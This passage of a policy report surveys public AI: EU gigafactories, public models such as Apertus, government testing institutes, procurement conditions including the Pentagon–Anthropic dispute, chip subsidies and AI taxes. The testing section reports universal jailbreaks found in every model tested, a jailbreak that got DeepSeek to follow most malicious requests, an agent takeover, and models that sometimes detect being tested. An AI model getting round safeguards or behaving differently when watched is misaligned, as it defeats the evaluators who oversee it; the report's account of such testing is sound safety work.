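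Those customers may include the American cloud companies that Europe wants to depend on less. They may also keep control over the computing they rent, and the EU's sovereignty conditions need not apply to it. Open Future, a European digital policy group, sees a contradiction here. Renting to large foreign customers would help pay for the sites, but a government would have little leverage over Amazon if a gigafactory needed Amazon's money to survive.

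Even with guaranteed purchases on offer, the European Commission had received no bids when it moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Two weeks before the new deadline, Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission was demanding more powerful chips, which pushed bidders towards Nvidia's most expensive ones. Regional governments were still helping their candidates prepare. In mid-November, for example, officials in Catalonia approved the sale of land for a site at Móra la Nova, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026).

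Existing public machines are much smaller than the largest private data centre. Epoch AI estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (September 2026) that Colossus 2, which trains models for Elon Musk's xAI, has a power capacity of about 946 megawatts, about 60 times that of JUPITER. Aurora, a US government supercomputer near Chicago and one of the biggest public machines, draws about 39 megawatts, so Colossus 2 has about 24 times its capacity. Aurora also spends much of its time on other science.

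The gigafactories would narrow the gap. If each chip and its supporting equipment used about 2 kilowatts, a site with 100,000 chips would need 200 megawatts, roughly a fifth of what Colossus 2 uses. All seven sites together would need about 1,200 megawatts, slightly more than Colossus 2. But the private companies will have built much more by 2028.

Some useful research needs less computing. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American public project, runs models with published weights on shared machines and lets researchers examine and alter their inner workings remotely. A university team can use it to study how a model represents a false statement, for example, without buying chips.

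### Public models

Switzerland has probably built the most thoroughly documented public model. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released the model, Apertus, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The team trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, from more than 1,000 languages. About 40% of the text was not in English.

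The Apertus team published the model's weights, its training code and the methods for rebuilding its training data. The team excluded text from websites whose owners had refused AI companies' data collectors, even if it had gathered the text before the refusal. Commercial developers rarely disclose their data in this much detail, so Apertus is a useful example of a public body setting a standard.

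A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a sixteenth of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law. The team estimated that training would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $18 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments.

Apertus roughly matched companies' open models of similar size from the year before, 2024. It averaged 67.5% across a set of general language tests, compared with 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 69.8% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5. It was further behind the best commercial models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, it scored about 70%, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored about 89% in May 2024.

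For people to use a published model, someone also has to pay for the computers that run it. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that the nonprofit Public AI Inference Utility offers Apertus to the public for free, on computers that donors in several countries provide. They argue that governments should pay for this kind of service as well as for training.

Singapore took a similar approach at first. In 2023 it announced a S$70 million programme to build language models for South-East Asia, where commercial models often handled local languages badly. Researchers at AI Singapore, a national programme, trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch, but built later ones on models that Meta, Google and Alibaba had published. A 2025 version based on Alibaba's Qwen ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on a regional test, although AI Singapore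 had helped to design the test.

Adapting a private model is much cheaper and gives users a better product sooner. But it does little to reduce dependence on the companies. AI Singapore can keep using the models it has downloaded, but it will fall behind unless Alibaba or another developer continues to publish new ones.

European governments have funded many models for individual languages, and Tan and colleagues concede that this spread the available computing too thinly for any of them to reach the frontier. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 institutions, is meant to correct this. It has more than 10 million chip-hours on four public supercomputers, over three times what DeepSeek reported using to train V3, though DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier experiments. But OpenEuroLLM's models so far are smaller and, by Tan and colleagues' account, unremarkable next to DeepSeek's. This suggests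 that Europe lacks more than computing, and experienced teams and good data probably matter as much.

Public computing has produced some widely used specialised models. LAION, a German nonprofit, trained models that connect text with images and sounds on public supercomputers. People downloaded its main audio model 14 million times a month in early 2026, more than twice as often as one of Meta's popular small language models. Specialised models may be a better use of a modest public budget than a general chatbot.

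### Public testing and safety research

Testing is the cheapest of the three kinds of provision. Britain's AI Security Institute, which began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, less than two-thirds of what a single training run at the 10²⁶ threshold would cost. It has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a public body can attract experts, at least when the work interests them.

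By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. It found a "universal jailbreak" in every system it examined, meaning a technique that gets round a model's safeguards on many different requests. For requests about biological weapons, finding one took about 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. These results are public evidence that safeguards can improve but do not yet hold against skilled attackers. The institute also funds outside work on keeping AI systems under control, through a programme that started with £15 million.

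Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's CAISI, has far less money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026. In September 2025 CAISI reported that, when it used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI also found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI model that can operate a computer, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

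Both institutes need companies' consent to access models before release, and neither can order a company to delay a release. Companies cooperate partly because the tests are useful to them. A developer that disliked the findings could share less next time, which gives officials a reason to soften what they publish. Politics can also change their work. In 2025 both governments renamed their institutes to remove the word "safety", and the Trump administration told CAISI to focus more on foreign models and American competitiveness.

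Another weakness is that models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Still, unlike Boeing's representatives, public testers are not paid by the company they examine. A law guaranteeing them access would make them much more effective at modest cost.

### Whether public AI can keep up

Critics doubt that a public model will ever be good enough to matter. OpenAI and Google already offer advanced models cheaply or for free, and the best public models have so far been a year or more behind. In the hospital example, a lag like this gives the private service a large advantage, so the public price does not usefully limit the private one.

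Defenders of public models reply that developers who have fallen behind can catch up cheaply. Sitaraman notes in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that DeepSeek surprised the American companies with a fraction of their resources. Many public services, such as translating letters, also don't need the newest model. But these arguments apply equally to private developers who are behind. Companies already publish good models that anyone can run, so a public model would lower prices only if it were better or cheaper than those.

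A public model is easier to defend as insurance. Tan and colleagues note that Alibaba withdrew its free coding service in April 2026 and that Meta is reportedly moving away from open models. If developers stopped publishing models, a government with its own team and computers could keep improving the last good open one. That protection is probably worth tens of millions of dollars a year to a rich country, though perhaps not tens of billions.

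### Waste, racing and chips

Public technology projects have often run late and over budget. AI chips also age quickly, so a gigafactory designed in 2026 could open with outdated equipment. Open Future points out that the EU is guessing that European companies will want very large training centres, when they might need many smaller ones.

Tan and colleagues answer that public bodies also produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope. The comparisons are imperfect because none of these had to compete with companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the same thing. Their better reply is that governments already spend a lot on AI through contracts and could redirect some of that money towards systems the public can inspect. Paying for computing only when it works, as the EU plans to do, also limits how much taxpayers can lose.

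Public AI might also speed up a race between countries. A well-funded national laboratory would be under pressure to beat foreign ones, and if it published its weights, criminals could use them too. Tan and colleagues admit that open models are often less safe than closed ones, because safety work needs steady funding. Apertus is too far behind to add much to any race. But a public model too weak to worry other countries won't make OpenAI lower its prices either, so governments have to decide whether they care more about avoiding a race or lowering prices. Public testing avoids this trade-off because it doesn't require a government to have its own frontier model.

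Almost all public AI also relies on American chips. Stan (2026) notes this about the gigafactories in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*. Isambard-AI, JUPITER and the Swiss machine that trained Apertus all use the same type of Nvidia chip. Public computing can free researchers from relying on Amazon or Microsoft, but it leaves Europe exposed to Nvidia's prices and American export controls. Some public laboratories buy from AMD as a second supplier, but it is also American. A European alternative would take many years to develop, so for now public ownership of a data centre offers only partial independence.

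### A CERN for AI

Several groups want countries to build a joint AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 because none of them could afford large particle accelerators alone. An AI version would combine the money, chips and researchers that Europe now divides among national projects.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a budget of €30–35 billion for the laboratory's first three years. That is many times what CERN spends, but Google's parent, Alphabet, spent about $91 billion on capital investment in 2025, around seven times the laboratory's proposed average annual budget. The laboratory could probably train strong models on that budget, but it would struggle to lead the field.

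CERN's rules are also hard to copy. Its founding treaty forbids military work and requires it to publish its results, terms that are easy to accept for particle physics. Member states of an AI laboratory would want its best models for their own armies and companies, and publishing dangerous models would be reckless. They would have to agree on who may use each model before they knew how powerful it would be.

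A joint laboratory could instead work only on safety. Lewis Ho and colleagues wrote in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that this could give safety researchers more computing and better access to models. But they thought it might draw researchers away from the companies where their work would have the most effect, and that the companies might refuse to share their most advanced models for security reasons. These problems seem easier to solve than those of running an international frontier developer. Researchers could divide their time between the laboratory and a company, and they could study a model on the developer's own servers. Governments would also find it easier to share the results, because a better method for detecting deception in AI models helps every country that uses such models.

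## Conditions attached to government contracts, subsidies and inputs

A government that does not want to build AI itself can still give developers something they want, such as a contract, a grant or a site for a data centre, and ask for particular conduct in return. A company will normally agree if meeting the condition costs it less than

*V* − *A*

where *V* is what the government's offer is worth to the company and *A* is what its best alternative is worth. Suppose a public site is worth $3 billion to a developer and its next best site is worth $2 billion. It would accept safety tests that cost $500 million, but not ones that cost $1.5 billion. If a neighbouring state then offered an equally good site without conditions, *V* − *A* would fall to zero and the developer would go there. The government has alternatives to weigh too, since it can refuse a company's terms only if it can find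 another supplier or do without.

### Federal rules for buying AI

The White House budget office writes most of the rules for civilian agencies, while the Pentagon largely follows its own. In April 2025 the budget office replaced the rules it had issued under President Biden.

| Rule | Date | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum on buying AI | April 2025 | Sellers may not train commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and contracts must make it easy to switch supplier |
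| Memorandum on using AI | April 2025 | Agencies must test and monitor "high-impact" AI, such as a system that helps decide who gets benefits |
| Memorandum on "unbiased" AI | December 2025 | Language models must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and sellers must provide basic documents about them |
| Pentagon AI strategy | January 2026 | Contracts must let the military put AI to "any lawful use" |

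None of the four requires a seller to show that its model won't help people build weapons or break into computers. But agencies already impose demanding technical conditions for other purposes. For example, a cloud service must pass a long security review before most agencies can use it, and companies go through the review because they want agencies as customers.

Agencies have less financial influence over frontier developers. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1, evidently to win users rather than revenue, so agencies could not achieve much by threatening to stop paying.

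Agencies can legally specify what they buy, but they have less freedom to regulate the rest of a supplier's business. In 2021 President Biden ordered federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19. Several appeals courts ruled against the order because it had too little to do with efficient purchasing. A rule requiring suppliers to test the models they sell to the government would be much safer legally than one covering every model they make.

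### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

In the best-known case of a government using its buying power on a frontier developer, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to loosen its limits on how Claude could be used. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). That ruling, by Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California, gives a detailed history of the dispute.

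In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" if it wanted Claude on a new military platform. Anthropic kept two of its restrictions and dropped most of the others. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Claude as a danger to the military and the second treated it as essential to the military. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

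The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. A day later Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei to say "we are very close here".

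Anthropic went to court in both San Francisco and Washington on 9 March. It filed in two places because companies must challenge a designation under the newer law in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). On 26 March, Judge Lin suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under the older law. Her injunction still allowed the Pentagon to choose another supplier.

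On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the danger of courts managing how the military gets AI during a conflict. Anthropic was therefore shut out of Pentagon contracts but could sell to other agencies. Defence contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work, according to MeriTalk.

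The two courts' later rulings also conflicted, partly because the laws use different words:

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Similar acts, and also "manipulate" a product |
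| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it in public. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair hearing and gone beyond what Section 3252 allows.

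According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's majority had "no quarrel" with her reading of that section but held that the 2018 Act requires no bad motive, so a company that limits its product for good reasons can still be a risk. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate subversion because it appears beside words such as "sabotage". Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

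On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). As of 20 November, the court had not decided and the exclusion remained in force. Morse expects the full court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

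### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government argues that elected leaders and military commanders should decide how to fight, within laws that Congress writes, and that an army cannot plan an operation around software whose maker might object halfway through. Michael claimed that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer said Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto" and might build hidden limits into its software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

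Anthropic replied that its limits were only written terms. It said it could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, or alter or switch off a model once the military had it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before using it. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. A contract term allowing "any lawful use" gives little protection where the law is out of date. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and its lawyer said the government could decline to buy Claude if it disliked the terms.

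The government has a good point about new versions, because a developer's training shapes how each one behaves and no test can rule out a hidden flaw. But it conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The risk of hidden flaws is therefore a reason to test every supplier's models more thoroughly, but a weak one for excluding a single supplier. The Pentagon can also fairly choose suppliers that accept its terms. Banning contractors from using Claude on unrelated work is much harder to justify, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling did not restore that ban.

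Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers and Catholic theologians backed Anthropic in briefs listed in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

### What the Pentagon's buying power achieved

The contract alone gave the Pentagon little power over Anthropic, because it was worth at most $100 million a year, about a three-hundredth of what Anthropic raised from investors in February 2026. The designations threatened far more revenue. Anthropic told Lin's court that the measures could cost it half or more of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with worries about the dispute. Anthropic still kept both limits.

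The Pentagon still got much of what it wanted because it had other suppliers. Anthropic had been the only AI company cleared for confidential military use, but OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon after the break (Kapoor, 2026, *US court suspends Pentagon sanctions against Anthropic*). By September, officials were preparing to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A large buyer can therefore weaken safety limits across a market without persuading every seller. One developer's refusal protects people only if its competitors also refuse or the law forbids the use.

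The dispute also gave other companies a reason to avoid a public dispute with the Pentagon. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, contractors may become more careful about publicising such disputes. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

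A different defense secretary could use the same buying power to tighten limits, for example by requiring suppliers to share the results of tests for hidden behaviour. An ordinary contract term would be enough, but the next secretary could remove it just as easily, so procurement is poorly suited to safeguards that have to last.

### Promising to buy something that does not exist yet

A buyer can also influence research by promising to pay for a product that nobody has made. Companies have often neglected vaccines for diseases of poor countries because the patients cannot pay much. Even if a rich government says it will buy such a vaccine, it can bargain the price down after the company has spent its research money. A binding contract solves this by fixing the price in advance. The company then has a financial reason to try if

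*p* × *R* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of success, *R* is the profit from the promised sales and *C* is the cost of the research.

In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation made a binding commitment of $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. Manufacturers agreed to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. The fund paid them another $3.50 for each early dose, and each company's share of the fund depended on how many doses it promised to supply. The target was 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million a year got 15% of the fund, or $225 million, which covered the extra payment on about 64 million doses.

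Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that the programme had immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. But the first vaccines were already nearly complete when the commitment began, so the money probably did more to build factories than to steer research. Some of the children would have been vaccinated without the programme.

The United States made larger promises during the Covid-19 pandemic. In July 2020 it agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine. Moderna received nearly $1 billion towards development and then an order worth about $1.5 billion. Both vaccines succeeded within months, so we cannot tell from these cases whether paying for results works better than funding development. When a government pays only for results, the company bears the cost of failure,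 which a small laboratory may not be able to afford.

An earlier American promise to buy a vaccine failed. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion for defences against biological and other attacks, under a programme called Project BioShield. Its first big contract offered a small company, VaxGen, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The government cancelled the contract in 2006 after VaxGen missed a deadline for starting a clinical trial. Taxpayers lost little money, but the country had waited two years without receiving any of the doses.

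A government could make a similar promise for AI safety tools, such as software that detects whether a model is hiding a dangerous behaviour. If the tool would cost $60 million to develop and had a 25% chance of working, a company would need to expect more than $240 million in profit from success. The contract would have to settle several points:

- What counts as working. For example, the tool might have to catch 90% of models in which examiners had planted a hidden behaviour, and wrongly flag no more than 1% of the others.
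- Who decides. A public body such as CAISI could run the test on models the seller had never seen.
- What the government gets. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so paying per dose makes no sense. A fixed sum could buy a licence for every developer to use the tool.
- How long it must keep working. Some of the payment should depend on how well the tool performs on later models.
- Access to frontier models. Outside researchers may need to study a model's inner workings, and only its developer can let them.

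Designing the test is the hardest part. A vaccine trial counts real illness, but this test would use behaviours planted in a model, which may be much easier to find than those that arise in training. Companies would design their tools to pass the test, and the government could end up paying for a tool that misses the real problem. The government would be wise to start with something easier to measure, such as the security of model weights, which it can test by hiring attackers to try to steal them.

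Officials generally cannot promise money that Congress has not provided, so a large commitment would need a law like the Project BioShield Act. Agencies can already offer smaller sums as prizes. A tool funded either way would make AI safer only if developers used it, and agencies could require its use in the models they buy.

### Conditions on chip subsidies

The CHIPS Act provided $39 billion for American chip factories, and Congress attached conditions. A company that takes the money may not significantly expand advanced chip production in China for ten years, and it must repay the grant if it does. It also may not spend the grant on dividends or share buybacks.

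The Commerce Department added conditions for companies that wanted over $150 million. They had to plan childcare for their workers and share part of any unexpectedly large profits, up to 75% of their grant. Large chipmakers including Intel, TSMC and Samsung still took the money, which suggests that companies will accept a fairly long list of conditions if the subsidy is big enough.

But officials can later drop the conditions. When the government exchanged Intel's grants for shares in 2025, it gave up the profit-sharing and repayment terms on the money it had already paid.

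Chip subsidies reach AI developers only indirectly. A future grant could require a chipmaker to build in features that help locate smuggled chips or prevent tampering. It could not easily make OpenAI test a model, since OpenAI would not receive the grant. The government had also committed most of the CHIPS Act money in signed agreements by early 2025, and it cannot simply add terms to those.

### A share of chip sales to China

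American chipmakers need licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold there in return for licences. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 there if the government received a 25% share.

The first arrangement had a doubtful legal basis. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control law of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications. In January 2026 the administration got around these bans by routing the China-bound chips, which are mostly made in Taiwan, through the United States for testing. It charged a 25% tariff when they arrived, making the payment a tax on imports. A court might still treat it as a disguised export tax.

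The revenue share does nothing for safety and may do harm, because it gives the US government a financial reason to approve sales that export controls are meant to prevent. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of H200s to China, the government would collect $2.5 billion. The revenue also depends on Chinese demand. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of its H20 chips in the quarter to October 2025, partly because Beijing had discouraged companies from buying them.

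The January rules also attached more useful conditions. An independent American laboratory must check the chips, the buyer must have adequate security, and exports to China may not exceed half the number sold to American customers. Officials could also set conditions on chip exports to friendlier countries, where American developers are building large data centres. An export licence could require a data centre's operator to protect model weights from theft and report very large training runs. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a broad rule with security conditions for foreign data centres, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, before most of it took effect.

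### Land, power and permits

Data centres need land and a great deal of electricity, and in some places a grid connection takes several years. Governments have leverage over developers because they control access to these inputs, and some already attach conditions to the power supply to protect other electricity customers. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator cut power to new, very large users in an emergency. Ohio's utility regulator requires new large data centres served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they reserve, even if they use less.

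In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to lease federal land for frontier AI data centres. Developers would have had to meet security standards and evaluate the national security risks of models they built there. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 but kept the idea of using federal land. The Energy Department chose four sites the same week, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

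Local permits are less suitable for steering AI developers. When officials demand land or money for a building permit, the Supreme Court requires the demand to relate to the building's effects and to be roughly proportional to them. A city can ask a data centre to limit its noise or pay for a road. An order to test models for their ability to design viruses has little to do with the building, and most planning laws would not authorise it. Utility regulators have a similar problem, because their powers concern prices and reliable supply.

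Developers can also avoid conditions by looking elsewhere. States compete for data centres, often with generous tax breaks, and some companies generate their own electricity. For example, xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis site while it waited for enough grid power.

### Which offers could carry safety conditions

| What the government offers | Possible safety condition | Legal basis | Main weakness |
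|---|---|---|---|
| A contract for an AI model | Independent tests before delivery | Strong for models the agency buys | The developer can refuse the contract |
| An advance purchase | A performance standard for a safety tool | Congress must provide the money | A good test is hard to write |
| A chip subsidy | Security features in chips | Broad for new grants | The money goes to chipmakers |
| An export licence for chips | Security and reporting at foreign data centres | Strong on security grounds | It does not reach data centres in the United States |
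| A lease of federal land | Tests and security for models trained on the site | Fairly strong, with a precedent from 2025 | Private land is available |
| A grid connection or local permit | Emergency power cuts | Weak unless the aim is to protect the grid or neighbours | Other states may ask for less |

The Constitution limits how far these conditions can go. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving money to fight AIDS abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could control how the groups used its money but could not make them profess its views. A developer could raise a similar objection if a lease required it to endorse an official position on AI. A duty to test the models it trains on the site would be much easier to defend.

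Of these options, leasing federal land looks like the most promising way to steer American developers. A data centre can cost tens of billions of dollars and take years to build, so a site available sooner may be worth far more to a developer than a $100 million contract. The developer also cannot move the building to escape the lease's safety terms. Congress could write those terms into law so that a new administration could not quietly waive them for a developer it favoured.

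## Taxes, liability and insurance

Taxes and lawsuits apply to a developer whether or not it agrees to them, unlike a lease of federal land. Both can make a company pay for harm it does to outsiders and leave it to work out the cheapest way to reduce that harm. They work less well when the harm is rare and enormous, because nobody knows how much to charge and the company may be unable to pay.

### A tax equal to the harm

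In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing an activity according to the harm it does to outsiders. Suppose a factory's smoke does $30 of damage per tonne. If the government charges $30 a tonne, the factory will cut every tonne that costs less than $30 to remove and pay the tax on the rest. To set the tax, officials need to know how much damage the smoke does, but they don't need to know how to run the factory.

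For a rare disaster, the right tax is the probability of the disaster multiplied by its cost. If an activity had a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage, the tax would be $100 billion a year; at a 0.01% chance, it would be $1 billion. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent forecasting record, put it at 0.38%. A tax based on the experts' estimate would be about eight times as high as one based on the superforecasters'.

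If officials misjudged the risk of a disaster, they would discover the mistake only slowly. Even if the chance were 1% a year, there would be about a 90% chance of a decade without a disaster, so officials would learn little from ten quiet years.

Most AI harms have no measurable unit to tax. Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that a fixed limit is usually better than a tax when going slightly too far would be very harmful. This is a good argument for using standards or licences against the worst AI risks.

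### Taxes on computing, use and profit

A tax meant to change conduct raises less money the better it works, as when smokers quit because of a cigarette duty. A tax meant to share gains should change conduct as little as possible. Three taxes on AI companies differ in which aim they suit:

| Tax | Likely effect on conduct | Value for sharing gains |
|---|---|---|
| On computing | Smaller training runs and more efficient methods | Raises money even before a company makes a profit |
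| On AI use | Higher prices and less use, harmless uses included | Grows as AI spreads, though customers pay part of it |
| On excess profit | Little, if the tax spares a normal return on investment | Takes most from the most successful companies |

A 10% tax on a $140 million training run would cost $14 million, which would hardly slow a leading developer. A much higher rate might, but it would burden cautious and reckless companies equally and give both a reason to train abroad. The government could offer a discount for models that pass safety tests, but this would require agreed tests, which licensing also needs and which do not exist.

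In 2025, Dario Amodei suggested a tax on AI use, with perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue going to the government. A company with $50 billion in revenue would pay $1.5 billion, or about $4 per US resident.

An excess profits tax applies only to profits above a normal return. Suppose a developer has invested $400 billion and earns $100 billion, and the normal return is 10%. The first $40 billion is exempt, and a 50% tax on the rest raises $30 billion. The company still gains by earning more, because it keeps half of each extra dollar. Norway taxes oil profits at 78% and still attracts investment, partly because it refunds the tax value of companies' losses. Oil fields cannot move, but an AI company can assign its patents and software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. The tax would also raise nothing from a developer that was still losing money. A tax paid in shares, as in the Sanders bill,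 avoids that problem.

### The windfall clause

An AI developer could also sign a binding commitment to give away part of its profits if they ever exceeded a set share of the world's total output. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

Suppose a clause requires a company to pay 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of profits above that. World output is about $120 trillion, so a company would start paying once its profits passed $120 billion. Alphabet earned about $132 billion in 2025 and would owe only $120 million. A company that earned $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion.

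The promise is cheap to make early. If a company thinks it has a 1% chance of owing $171 billion, the expected cost is $1.7 billion, and it may gain goodwill from staff and governments. But a company that did become that rich would have an enormous incentive to avoid paying, for example by moving its profits to a company that had not signed.

No frontier developer is known to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI made a similar commitment in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised the surplus to its nonprofit. It dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring and instead gave the nonprofit a 26% stake and a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The cap was voluntary and ended before any surplus was due, which is a bad sign for the windfall clause.

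### How much of AI's income the public would need

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, models how capable AI must be before the public's share of its income could fund a large payment to everyone. The test case is $12,000 a year for each American adult, or about 11% of GDP. Public revenue, as a share of GDP, is

*Θ*(1 − *c*)*R*

where *Θ* is the share of AI income that the public captures through taxes or ownership, *c* is the share that goes on running costs, and *R* is income from automated work as a share of GDP. That income grows with *γ*, the productivity of AI on the tasks it can do, compared with automation before AI:

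*R* = *γ*^(1−*ρ*) *α*^(1−*ρ*) *A*^*ρ* *κ*^*ρ*

Here *α* is the share of tasks that machines can do, *A* is general efficiency, and *κ* is the ratio of capital to yearly output. The number *ρ* is negative, which means that cheap automated work cannot easily replace the work that people still do. Setting revenue equal to the payment, *b*, and solving for *γ* gives the threshold:

*γ*\* = [*b* / (*Θ*(1 − *c*) *α*^(1−*ρ*) *A*^*ρ* *κ*^*ρ*)]^*σ*, where *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*)

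Nayebi sets *c* at 60%, *α* at 42% and *σ* at 0.66. The first formula gives the last column of this table, and the last formula gives the threshold in the bottom row.

| Public capture (*Θ*) | AI productivity needed (*γ*\*) | Income from automated work needed, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5%, the effective US corporate tax rate | 5.6 | 190% |
| 20.6%, Sweden's corporate tax rate | 4.4 | 133% |
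| 33%, Nayebi's benchmark | 3.2 | 83% |
| 100%, full nationalisation | About 1.6 | 28% |

Nayebi recommends about a third because the threshold falls fastest up to that point. Going from 14.5% to 33% lowers the threshold by 2.4, while going from there to full nationalisation lowers it by only another 1.6.

The first two rows require an unrealistic amount of income from automated work, as the last column shows. That income is part of GDP in the model, so it cannot exceed 100% of GDP. At today's rate of capture, no AI could fund the payment, however capable. Even with one-third capture, 83% of GDP would have to go to the owners of automation, while the owners of all capital now receive roughly 40%. This strengthens Nayebi's main point that more capable AI will not pay for broad benefits by itself, but it makes the one-third benchmark look optimistic. A payment of 5% of GDP is more plausible.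 With one-third capture, it would require a *γ* of 1.9, and 38% of GDP would have to go to the owners of automation.

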